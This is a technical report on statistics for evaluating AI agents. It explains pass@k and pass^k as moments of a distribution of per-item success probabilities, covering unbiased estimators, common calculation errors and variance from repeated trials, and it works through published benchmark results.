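# Pass@k and Pass^k as Moments of One Distribution of Success Probabilities

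## Repeated trials, success probabilities and the two scores

Pass@k and pass^k ("pass at k" and "pass hat k") are two scores for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Evaluators compute both scores from several runs of the same agent on each benchmark item. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on a randomly drawn item succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. At k = 1, both equal the agent's average success rate, called pass@1.

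Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely for the same agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for one coding agent, all from the same ten runs per item. All three scores summarize how the agent's chance of success varies from item to item, which also determines how often many copies of the agent fail together.

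### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle two runs on the same input should match exactly.

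Repeated runs of the same model with the same settings can produce different benchmark scores. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks an agent to fix a reported bug or add a feature in a real software project and uses automated tests to decide whether it succeeded. They combined each model with two scaffolds (the program around the model that passes it instructions and carries out its tool calls) and two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on every item, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% on one of the scaffolds.

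One cause of variation between trials is server load. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that a server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load. Batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds, and a tiny rounding difference is enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. Agents have further sources of chance, such as the timing of their tools or the replies of a simulated customer.

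A single swapped token can change the outcome of a run, because every later token and tool call depends on all the earlier tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues follow two temperature-0 runs of Qwen3-32B on a small change to Django, a Python web framework. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "search for" a class and the other with "check" the source code. The first run then searched a single file, whose path it had assumed, and eventually inserted the new code where it broke Python's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the item.

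### Items, trials and the distribution of p

An *item* is a benchmark task or prompt on which evaluators can run the agent repeatedly. A *trial* is one fresh run of the agent on an item, which a grader marks as a success or a failure, and n is the number of trials per item. The *success probability* p of an item is the chance that a trial on it succeeds. These terms are close to those in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which uses "task" where this report uses "item".

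A model's success probability can vary widely between problems in the same benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems on which the same model had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The first problem was to add 1 to every number in a list, and the last was to write a function that reverses a given method of scrambling text.

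An agent's success probability p on an item depends on the agent, the setup and the grader, as well as the item's difficulty. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the company ran one model with one scaffold on all of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and varied only how strictly the system enforced limits on memory and processing power. Average success was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under the strictest ones. One item asks for a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing the usual data-science packages, which works when memory is plentiful. Under tight limits, the machine runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution, so an item that is feasible in one laboratory can be nearly impossible in another.

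The grader can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. Anthropic found several faults, including ambiguous instructions and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Since several things changed at once, the increase can't be attributed to the grader alone, but it shows how many of an agent's apparent failures can have other causes. The guide adds a rule of thumb that if a strong model fails all of a hundred trials on an item, the item is most likely broken. Anyone who studies items with p near zero has to consider this possibility.

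For a given agent, setup and grader, p is a definite number for each item, though usually an unknown one. Repeated trials randomise the outcome and leave p where it is. Collecting the p of every item gives the *difficulty distribution* F. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, illustrate it with the smallest possible case. Suppose there are two types of item. A random draw yields the first type with probability 0.75, and on it the agent succeeds with p = 0.2. It yields the second with probability 0.25, and there p = 0.8. F then puts weight 0.75 on the value 0.2 and weight 0.25 on the value 0.8, and average success is

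0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

The weights in F come from the mix of items and the values come from the agent's performance, so a change in either can change F. The spread of F describes real differences between items, so it would remain even if we knew every p exactly. The average success probability in the example is 0.35, although no item has that probability. An agent with p = 0.35 on every item would have the same average.

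### Where the two scores come from

Pass@k grew out of research on programs that write programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated line-by-line descriptions into C++ code. They reported its "success rate at B", the share of test examples for which it produced an accepted program within B trials. Each trial consisted of compiling one candidate program and running it on a few public test cases. The best version solved 44.7% of the examples within 100 trials, compared with about a quarter when it had to rely on its first translation. These trials were successive steps in a search through different candidates rather than fresh repetitions of the same attempt.

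Chen and colleagues, who credit this earlier work, used the score in its present form to evaluate Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a correct program has to pass. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. They used a large k because programmers also try things and fix them, and generating many candidates and keeping one that passes the tests roughly imitates that process.

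*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for tasks that call for reliability and kept pass@k for tasks where the aim is to discover a solution. It tests customer service agents, which have to talk to a customer (played by a second language model), follow company policy and change orders or flight bookings in a database. The grader compares the final state of the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the customer received the required information. An agent in this job can't make eight attempts at cancelling a flight and keep the best one. GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on about 61% of the retail items in a single trial, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

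Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues later treated consistency as one dimension of reliability, alongside robustness, predictability and safety, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They held that all four are independent of raw capability. Pass^k doesn't isolate consistency in that sense, because an agent that fails an item on every trial is perfectly consistent on that item, but the item adds nothing to its pass^k.

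### What pass@k leaves out

Many practitioners distrust pass@k. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls it "exponentially forgiving" in his essay *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. His example is a twenty-sided die that has to show one particular face, which succeeds 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. He argues that people who use agents don't count one success in ten attempts as a success. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, makes a similar case with an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is about 97% and its pass^3 about 34%. Schmid reads the 34% as the chance that three consecutive requests all succeed. That is right for three unrelated requests, but pass^k measures k trials on one item, and consecutive requests are normally different items. The two chances are equal only if every request has the same success probability p. If p varies between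 requests, an agent that averages 70% has a pass^3 above 34%.

The complaint is strongest where nobody can tell which run succeeded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k is the score of the best of k samples when the choice is made by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. An autocomplete tool has no such oracle and should show the user one suggestion. Codex-S, a further trained version of Codex, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 77.5% with 100 samples when the unit tests selected the best one. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model instead gave 44.5%. Without the tests, the gain over a single sample fell from almost 40 points to about 7.

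The argument for pass@k is that it is worth knowing what an agent can solve, even if it rarely does. Brooker accepts the score for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no human in the loop. Pass@k can also help diagnose what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning (further training that rewards successful runs) on a benchmark of business tasks. Average success rose in all five business areas, including from 0.479 to 0.624 in banking support. At k = 5 the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Training had apparently made the model succeed more often on items it could already solve occasionally, while making few new items solvable, which average success alone would not have shown. Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading pass@k as a forecast,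 since it describes repeated sampling from the present model and sets no limit on what more training could achieve.

So the complaint is a valid objection to quoting pass@k as if it described a user's experience, but it doesn't invalidate the quantity itself. It is useful in itself to know whether all k trials on an item fail, whether or not anyone picks out the successes.

### Independence for a given item, and moments

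Calculations with k trials need an assumption about how the trials relate. The usual one is *conditional independence*: for any given item, every trial has the same p, and the outcome of one trial has no influence on the outcome of another. τ-bench comes close to this by design. Yao and colleagues gave each trial of an item the same instructions and the same rules for how the database responds, so that only the wording of the messages varied as the two language models sampled them afresh. A failed conversation leaves nothing behind that could trip up the next one. (Where trials share leftover files or an overloaded machine, the assumption breaks.)

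Outcomes that are conditionally independent given the item can still be related when the item is unknown. Take the two types of item again and suppose that the agent has just failed on a randomly drawn one. The failure raises the probability that the item is of the type with p = 0.2 from 0.75 to 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92. This lowers the chance that a second trial on the same item succeeds from 0.35 to about 0.25. The first trial doesn't affect the second but gives information about the item they share, so failures cluster on certain items even when the trials on each item are independent.

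The mathematical tool for this clustering is the moment. The k-th *moment* of p is the average of p^k over F. The first moment is average success, 0.35 in the example. The second is

0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19,

whereas an agent with p = 0.35 on every item would have a second moment of 0.35² ≈ 0.12. Two agents with equal average success can thus differ in every higher moment. Joint failure works in the same way with 1 − p, the chance of failure, in place of p.

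If conditional independence holds, giving the same item to several copies of one agent is equivalent to running more trials on that item. Suppose evaluators have run n = 10 trials per item, and on some item all ten failed. If the item's success probability p is 0.05, ten failures have a probability of about 60%, and a hundred copies would all fail only about 0.6% of the time. If p is 0.005, as for the hardest of the three problems from Chen and colleagues, ten failures have a probability of about 95%, and a hundred copies would all fail about 61% of the time. The ten trials look the same in both cases, but the probability that all hundred copies fail differs by a factor of about a hundred. Evaluators therefore need to know how much they can learn from n trials per item about how often many copies working on the same item would all fail.

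## How one distribution produces average success, pass@k and pass^k

Take one item on which the agent has success probability p. If k trials on it are independent, all k succeed with probability p × p × ... × p = p^k, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one trial succeeds unless all of them fail, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark score is the average of such a probability over the items. Writing E[...] for the average over the difficulty distribution F,

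pass@1 = E[p]

pass^k = E[p^k]

R(k) = E[(1 − p)^k]

pass@k = 1 − R(k).

R(k) is the *joint failure rate*, the chance that all k trials on a randomly drawn item fail. These formulas hold for any shape of F. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes pass@k as an integral over the distribution of p and describes the formula as general. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the same formula with particular shapes of F to work out how fast R(k) falls when k is large.

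Pass@k and pass^k both apply the formula for k trials to each item's success probability, then average the results. Milletarì and Kundu warn that applying the formula to a pooled success rate generally gives a different quantity. In their example with two types of item (75% of items at p = 0.2 and 25% at p = 0.8), pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.2³ + 0.25 × 0.8³ = 0.134. Cubing the average success rate of 0.35 gives 0.043, about a third of that.

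Two simple facts help in reading the scores. If we relabel successes as failures, p becomes 1 − p and pass^k becomes R(k), so anything true of pass^k near p = 1 is true of R(k) near p = 0. Also, k trials either all succeed, all fail or give a mixture, so

pass@k − pass^k = 1 − R(k) − pass^k = the chance of a mixture.

The coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Five trials on a randomly drawn item therefore all fail 47.1% of the time and produce a mix of successes and failures 37.4% of the time.

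### Two trials and the variance of p

For k = 2, multiplying out (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p + p² and averaging gives R(2) = 1 − 2·pass@1 + pass^2, or

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1.

This also follows without algebra. The number of successes in two trials is 1 if at least one succeeds, plus another 1 if both do. The average number of successes is therefore pass@2 + pass^2, and it also equals twice the average success. So if two agents have the same average success, the one with the higher pass^2 has a pass@2 that is lower by the same amount. Readers can use this identity to check published tables for errors.

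The variance of p, which measures how much items differ, is the average of p² minus the square of the average:

Var(p) = pass^2 − (pass@1)².

In the two-type example, pass^2 is 0.19 and pass@2 is 0.51. They add up to 0.70, twice the average success rate of 0.35. The variance is 0.19 − 0.35² = 0.0675, and the standard deviation is 0.26.

Var(p) is also the covariance between the outcomes of two trials on the same item. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the product of two outcomes is 1 only when both succeed, so its average is pass^2. Subtracting the product of the two averages gives the covariance, pass^2 − (pass@1)². Milletarì and Kundu derive the same result. Dividing the covariance by pass@1 × (1 − pass@1) gives the correlation, which is 0.0675/0.2275, or about 0.30, in the example. If every item had the same p, the correlation would be zero.

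### Converting one curve into the other

The same expansion works for every k. By the binomial theorem,

R(k) = 1 − k·pass^1 + C(k,2)·pass^2 − C(k,3)·pass^3 + ... ± pass^k,

where C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j things from k, and pass^1 is just pass@1. The signs alternate, and the last one is plus if k is even. For k = 3 the two-type example gives 1 − 3 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.19 − 0.134 = 0.386. The direct calculation, 0.75 × 0.8³ + 0.25 × 0.2³, gives the same number.

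Swapping successes and failures in this formula gives pass^k in terms of R(1), ..., R(k). The exact values of pass^j for every j up to k therefore determine pass@j for every j up to k, and vice versa. Up to k, both curves contain the same information about F, which is its first k moments.

Publishing only pass@k or only pass^k is still risky. Converting one to the other requires the whole curve, so pass^20 alone doesn't determine R(20). The conversion also greatly magnifies rounding errors. For k = 20, the largest coefficient is 184,756, and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to about a million. If a paper rounds its pass^j values to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, each may be off by up to 0.00005. The worst-case error in R(20) is then above 50, although R(20) must lie between 0 and 1. Evaluators who want readers to be able to calculate both curves should publish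 the number of successes on each item.

### Why the average alone misleads

People often take an agent's average success and raise it to the k-th power to guess how often k trials all succeed. Unless k = 1 or every item has the same p, the guess is too low. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least the function of the average. For p^k the proof takes two lines. Let m be average success. The curve p^k lies on or above its tangent at m, so for every item

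p^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(p − m).

The last term averages to zero over items because p − m does, so pass^k ≥ m^k. The same argument with 1 − p in place of p gives R(k) ≥ (1 − m)^k.

Calculating from the average therefore understates pass^k, which makes the agent look less reliable than it is. It also understates how often all k attempts fail, which is the more dangerous mistake for anyone counting on several attempts to produce one success. The agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment averaged 34.4% success. Calculating from that average gives a pass^5 of 0.5% (0.344^5), but the reported value is 15.5%. The same method gives a 12.1% chance that all five trials fail (0.656^5), but they actually fail 47.1% of the time.

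Pass^k also can't exceed pass@1, because p^k is never larger than p. Likewise, R(k) can't exceed 1 − pass@1. An agent reaches both limits if it always succeeds on some items and always fails on the rest.

### Three populations with the same average

Suppose three agents all have an average success of 0.9 but differ in how p varies between items.

- *Uniform*: every item has p = 0.9.
- *All-or-nothing*: 90% of items have p = 1 and 10% have p = 0.
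- *Beta(9,1)*: p follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. Here the density is 9p^8, so most items are close to 1, and only about 0.2% have a p below one half.

For Beta(9,1), pass^k is 9/(9 + k) and R(k) is 1/C(k + 9, 9), which is 1/24,310 at k = 8.

| Population | pass^8 | R(8) | pass^100 | R(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.43 | 10^−8 | 3 × 10^−5 | 10^−100 |
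| All-or-nothing | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Beta(9,1) | 0.53 | 4 × 10^−5 | 0.083 | 2 × 10^−13 |

A single trial per item can't distinguish these agents. The all-or-nothing agent has the best pass^8, but its copies also fail together far more often than the others' do, because they all fail on one item in ten, however many copies there are. The uniform agent has the worst pass^8 but almost never fails eight times in a row.

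### Large k and the two ends of F

As k grows, pass^k and R(k) depend on different items. At k = 100, an item with p = 0.999 contributes 0.90 to the average that makes up pass^100, an item with p = 0.99 contributes 0.37, and an item with p = 0.9 contributes less than 0.00003. Only items very close to p = 1 still count. For R(100) the corresponding items are those very close to p = 0, so an item with p = 0.01 contributes 0.37 and an item with p = 0.1 almost nothing. An item in the middle has practically no influence on either score. In the limit, pass^k approaches the share of items with p exactly 1, and R(k) the share with p exactly 0. (How fast R(k) gets there depends on how many items lie near zero.)

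This is why a low pass^k isn't evidence of joint failure by itself. A pass^8 of 0.43 fits the uniform population, where R(8) is 10^−8, but it also fits an agent that always succeeds on 43% of items and always fails on the other 57%, where R(8) is 0.57. R(k) can't exceed 1 − pass^k, so a high pass^k does limit joint failure, but this bound is loose when pass^k is low.

### Thinkingbox: 507 items with 20 trials each

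*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides data to test this. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, is the set of business tasks on which Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after fine-tuning. The 507 tasks come from five fields: retail, hotel booking, car insurance, support for a bank's own staff, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated user and the grader checks the final database. A trial fails if any database change is extra, missing or wrong. For thirty tasks, the grader also checks the final message.

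Every trial starts in its own session with a freshly reset database, which makes conditional independence plausible. The simulated user's wording also varies between trials. With 20 trials per item, the share of items with 20 successes directly estimates pass^20, and the share with no successes estimates R(20).

The paper's abstract reports a pass@1 of 65.36% and a pass^20 of 25.25% for the strongest model. Both figures are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which succeeded in all 20 trials on 128 of the 507 items. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a slightly higher average success rate, at 66.50%. The full results also include a pass^20 of 30.62% for GPT-5.4, which Li and colleagues calculated by raising each item's observed success rate to the twentieth power. This method counts an item with 19 successes as 0.36 of an item even though one trial failed, so the 25.25% based on counting items is the better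 measure.

If every item had the average success probability, GPT-5.4's pass^20 would be 0.6536^20, or about 0.02%. The observed 25.25% is more than a thousand times higher. Under the same assumption, all 20 trials would fail on fewer than one item in a billion, but GPT-5.4 failed every trial on 45 items, or 8.9%. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of both errors, and their size shows how widely p varies across a realistic set of items.

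| Model | pass@1 | 20 of 20 succeeded | 0 of 20 succeeded | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 items (47.5%) | 106 items (20.9%) | 160 items (31.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 items (25.2%) | 45 items (8.9%) | 334 items (65.9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 items (45.6%) | 147 items (29.0%) | 129 items (25.4%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 items (13.4%) | 31 items (6.1%) | 408 items (80.5%) |
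| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 items (13.8%) | 222 items (43.8%) | 215 items (42.4%) |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have average success rates too close to tell apart with 507 items. But Opus 5 succeeded every time on almost twice as many items as GPT-5.4, and failed every time on more than twice as many. GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 also have similar averages but differ greatly at both ends of the distribution. Astra is far more dependable as measured by pass^20, but 20 attempts by Astra would all fail on 29% of items, compared with 6% for Kimi-K3.

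Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 have nearly the same pass^20, but Opus 4.6 failed every trial on seven times as many items. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the paper's leaderboard and its chart of failure rates differ by several points for Opus 4.6 in some fields. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 show the same pattern on a smaller scale. GLM-5.1 succeeded in all 20 trials on 14 items and failed all 20 on 153, while Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in all 20 on 16 items and failed all 20 on 80.

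Average success only slightly narrows the range of possible joint failure rates. If GPT-5.4's pass@1 of 65.36% and pass^20 of 25.25% are exact, one population that fits both has about 25% of items at p = 1 and the rest at p = 0.54, which gives an R(20) of about two in ten million. Another has 31% of items at p = 0 and the rest at p = 0.95, which gives an R(20) of 31%. A reader can't tell from these two scores alone which R(20) is closer to the truth, but can tell from the number of items with no successes.

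In that count, Li and colleagues treated system errors, such as a failed call to the model, as failed trials, so some items' failures may be partly due to these errors. Also, 20 failures in a row don't prove that p = 0, since an item with p = 0.05 would still fail all 20 trials 36% of the time.

### Scores computed from k trials

Other scores based on repeated trials depend on the same moments. Suppose an evaluator runs k trials on each item, converts the k outcomes into a number by any rule, and averages that number over the items. A particular sequence of outcomes with c successes has probability p^c × (1 − p)^(k−c), which is a polynomial in p of degree k. An item's expected score is a weighted sum of these polynomials, one for each possible sequence, so it is a polynomial of degree at most k. Its average over F therefore depends only on the first k moments of p.

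This holds for any rule that uses only successes and failures, so if two agents have the same first k moments, every such score has the same expected value for both. A score that also uses the agent's transcripts or running costs could contain more information.

For example, when k = 2, the two-type population has first and second moments of 0.35 and 0.19, and so does a population with about 36% of items at p = 0 and 64% at p = 0.54. Any score computed from two trials per item therefore has the same average in both populations. However, the chance that 20 trials on a randomly chosen item all fail is 0.9% in the two-type population and 36% in the other.

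An instructive case is outcome consistency, part of the reliability measurements by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. Princeton University's *Methodology* page defines it as follows. Run each item K times, let p̂ be the observed share of successes, and let σ̂² be the sample variance of the outcomes, computed with K − 1 in the denominator. The item's consistency is

1 − σ̂² / (p̂(1 − p̂) + ε),

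clipped to the range from 0 to 1, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The page describes the score as measuring how much of the possible variance an agent realises, with values near 0 for outcomes that vary as much as possible.

For binary outcomes the formula does something simpler. The squared deviations from p̂ add up to K·p̂(1 − p̂), so σ̂² is always p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). If the runs are mixed, the ratio is K/(K − 1) whatever the mixture (ignoring ε), and the item's consistency is −1/(K − 1), which clipping raises to 0. If all runs agree, σ̂² is 0 and the consistency is 1. With K = 5, an item with four successes therefore scores 0, just like an item with two. The average over items is the share on which all runs agree, and its expected value is

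pass^K + R(K) = 1 − (pass@K − pass^K).

The conference version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* thanks four readers for spotting a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation of an earlier preprint. It defines the score as the average of (2p̂ − 1)² instead, still with five runs per item. Now four successes out of five score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), and p̂(1 − p̂) averages 0.8 × p(1 − p) over five runs, the expected score is

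1 − 3.2 × (pass@1 − pass^2) = 1 − 1.6 × (pass@2 − pass^2).

The expected value of the new score therefore depends only on the first two moments of p, even though evaluators run each item five times. The new score distinguishes degrees of disagreement better than the old version, but it contains less information about the ends of F.

Both versions of the score are functions of the gap between pass@k and pass^k, with k = 5 in the old version and k = 2 in the new one. Princeton University's *Key Findings* page reports low outcome consistency and a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k across all models. These findings describe the same disagreement between runs, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

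Both versions also treat success and failure alike, so neither shows which end of F the agreement comes from. Under the older definition, applied to all 20 Thinkingbox trials, GPT-6 Astra has a consistency of 75% and Kimi-K3 has 20%. Astra's trials all agreed on 378 items, and it failed every trial on 147 of them.

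## Estimating the scores from trial counts

Evaluators can't observe p or F directly. They have a table with one row per item, which gives the number of trials n and the number of successes c. To estimate pass@k and pass^k, they first compute for each item

estimate of pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(a,b) is 0 if b is larger than a. Then they average the results over all items, with equal weights. Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k formula, and Yao and colleagues added its counterpart for pass^k. Both require k to be at most n (anything beyond that needs an assumption about the shape of F).

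C(n,k) counts the k-trial subsets of the n trials, and C(c,k) counts the subsets that contain only successes. The pass^k estimate is therefore the share of k-trial subsets in which every trial succeeded. For an item with n = 10, c = 8 and k = 5, 56 of the 252 subsets contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.222. Only two trials failed, so every subset of five contains a success and the estimate of pass@5 is 1.

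These estimators are *unbiased*, which means that if evaluators repeated the experiment many times, the estimates would average to the true value. Any five trials chosen in advance all succeed with probability p^5. The estimate is an average over 252 such subsets, so its expected value is also p^5. The overlap between subsets affects the variance but not the expected value.

The argument relies on the n trials being independent attempts at the same item. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a use of the formula in which n is the number of test cases for a single program. If a program passes eight of its ten tests, 0.222 is the chance that five tests picked at random all pass. This figure does not measure whether a second attempt would produce a working program.

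A few practical points matter when applying the formulas:

- Binomial coefficients get very large. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and k up to 100, and C(200,100) is about 9 × 10^58. They recommend multiplying the ratio out term by term. In the example, 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 0.222, which is the chance of drawing five successes in a row without putting any trial back.
- If some items have more trials than others, each item's estimate should use its own n, as in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026). Pooling all the trials would give more weight to the items with more trials.
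- All scores should come from the same setup. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Scores from two temperatures describe two different distributions F, so the relations between moments no longer hold.

The documentation of scorio, a Python library for such calculations, has a small example that is useful for testing code. Two items are tried five times each, and the first succeeds three times and the second four times. The estimates are 0.70 for pass@1, 0.95 for pass@2 and 0.45 for pass^2.

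### Two common errors

The first common error is to use each item's observed success rate, c/n, as if it were the true success probability, which gives (c/n)^k for pass^k and 1 − (1 − c/n)^k for pass@k. Statisticians call this a *plug-in* estimate. For n = 10 and k = 5, the plug-in and unbiased estimates of pass^5 compare as follows.

| Successes in 10 trials | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
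|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| 8 | 0.222 | 0.328 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.168 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.031 |

The plug-in estimate corresponds to drawing five trials with replacement, so the same success can count several times. Milletarì and Kundu point out that reusing an old run isn't the same as getting a new independent outcome. If the true p is 0.8, pass^5 is 0.328, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.406 over repeated experiments with ten trials each, and 0.360 with 25 trials each.

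For pass@k the bias is downward instead. An item with p = 0.2 has a pass@5 of 0.672, but the plug-in estimate from ten trials averages 0.594. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. They also warn that taking more samples can by itself make results look better. Two laboratories that test the same agent with different n would therefore report different values of pass@k.

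Which estimate is more accurate for a single item depends on p. At p = 0.5, n = 10 and k = 5, the root-mean-square error is 0.103 for the plug-in estimate and 0.074 for the unbiased one. At p = 0.8, the plug-in estimate is marginally better (0.284 against 0.289) because it varies slightly less. However, averaging over the many items in a benchmark reduces chance error but not bias. With 500 items at p = 0.8, the chance error of the unbiased estimate falls to about 0.013, while the plug-in estimate remains 0.079 too high on average.

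The second common error is to raise the pooled average success rate to the k-th power, the shortcut from the previous section. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, reports an average success rate of 73.79% for Kimi-K3, a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%. Cubing the average success rate gives a pass^3 of only 40.2%. The same shortcut, applied to the average failure rate, gives a pass@3 of 98.2%. All three trials would then fail on 1.8% of items, compared with 12.4% under the reported pass@3.

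The pooling error has the opposite sign to the plug-in bias. More trials per item reduce the plug-in bias but not the pooling error, which would remain even if evaluators knew the average success probability exactly.

### Why each curve should come from the counts

The alternating sum that converts pass^k into R(k) magnifies sampling noise as well as rounding errors. For k = 5, it multiplies the values of pass^1 to pass^5 by 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. Suppose that the five values come from separate sets of trials, each with a *standard error* (the typical size of its chance error) of 1 percentage point. The standard error of R(5) is then

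√(5² + 10² + 10² + 5² + 1²) ≈ 16 percentage points.

For k = 10 it is about 430 points, which makes the result useless.

If all the pass^j values are unbiased estimates from the same table, their errors are related and cancel out in the alternating sum, which in exact arithmetic equals the direct estimate of R(k). But at k = 100 the largest coefficient is about 10^29, and ordinary software stores numbers to about 16 digits, so rounding alone can make the result useless. Computing both curves directly from the counts avoids this problem.

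The points on a curve computed from one table also share the same trials, so a few lucky trials can raise the curve at every k. The curve can therefore look smooth even when the estimates are imprecise.

### The variance for a single item

How far the estimate for one item is likely to be off depends on how much the subsets overlap. Suppose we pick two subsets of k trials at random and they share r trials. Together they contain 2k − r different trials, so both consist only of successes with probability p^(2k−r). If they were unrelated, this probability would be p^(2k). Averaging the difference over all possible overlaps gives the exact variance of the pass^k estimate, which Milletarì and Kundu derive:

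Var = sum over r = 1, ..., k of w(r) × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)),

w(r) = C(k,r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n,k).

Here w(r) is the probability that the two subsets share exactly r trials. Pairs of subsets with no trial in common contribute nothing. For k = 1 the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance of the pass@k estimate.

For p = 0.8, n = 10 and k = 5, the standard error of the pass^5 estimate is 0.29, almost as large as the true value of 0.33. Running only five trials and checking whether all succeeded also gives an unbiased estimate, but its standard error is 0.47. Splitting ten trials into two separate groups of five and averaging the results reduces the standard error to 0.33, so using all 252 subsets gives a slightly more precise estimate from the same ten trials. The pass@5 estimate for this item has a standard error of only 0.004, because five failures in a row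 are very unlikely at p = 0.8.

Since p is unknown, evaluators substitute c/n for it in the variance formula. This is a reasonable way to estimate the standard error, and it doesn't make the score itself a plug-in estimate.

A cautious alternative is to use the value of p that makes the variance largest. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) does this for pass@k. On the 974 Python problems of the benchmark MBPP, the worst-case 95% margins in its two settings are 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points. The paper concludes that n should be at least two to four times k. The same calculation for n = 10 and k = 5 gives a standard error of at most 0.33 per item, or a 95% margin of about 2.9 points for 500 items. These margins cover only the noise from repeated runs on a fixed set of items.

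### Variation between items and noise within them

We can use a benchmark score to estimate how well the agent does on the tested items, or how well it would do on a wider population of similar items. Running more trials on each item can make the uncertainty about the tested items as small as we like, but some uncertainty about the population would remain even if we knew p for every tested item, because other items might be harder or easier.

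If the M items on a benchmark are independent draws from the population, the variance of average success is

(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n) / M.

Var(p) is the variance between items, and E[p(1 − p)]/n is the noise from running only n trials on each item. Running more trials per item reduces only the noise, while adding items reduces the contribution of both terms. The variance for pass^k splits the same way, into the variance of p^k between items and the within-item noise given by the overlap formula.

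Milletarì and Kundu illustrate how ignoring this structure can understate the standard error. They drew a success probability for each of 20 items uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 trials per item. Average success was 0.4825, with a standard error of 0.073 when items were treated as the units. Treating all 400 outcomes as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, about a third as large. The standard error from noise within items alone was 0.020.

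Extra trials make the mistake worse. With 100 trials per item, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.065, hardly an improvement, because there are still only 20 items. The pooled calculation would give about 0.011, so rerunning the same 20 items could make a result look more and more precise.

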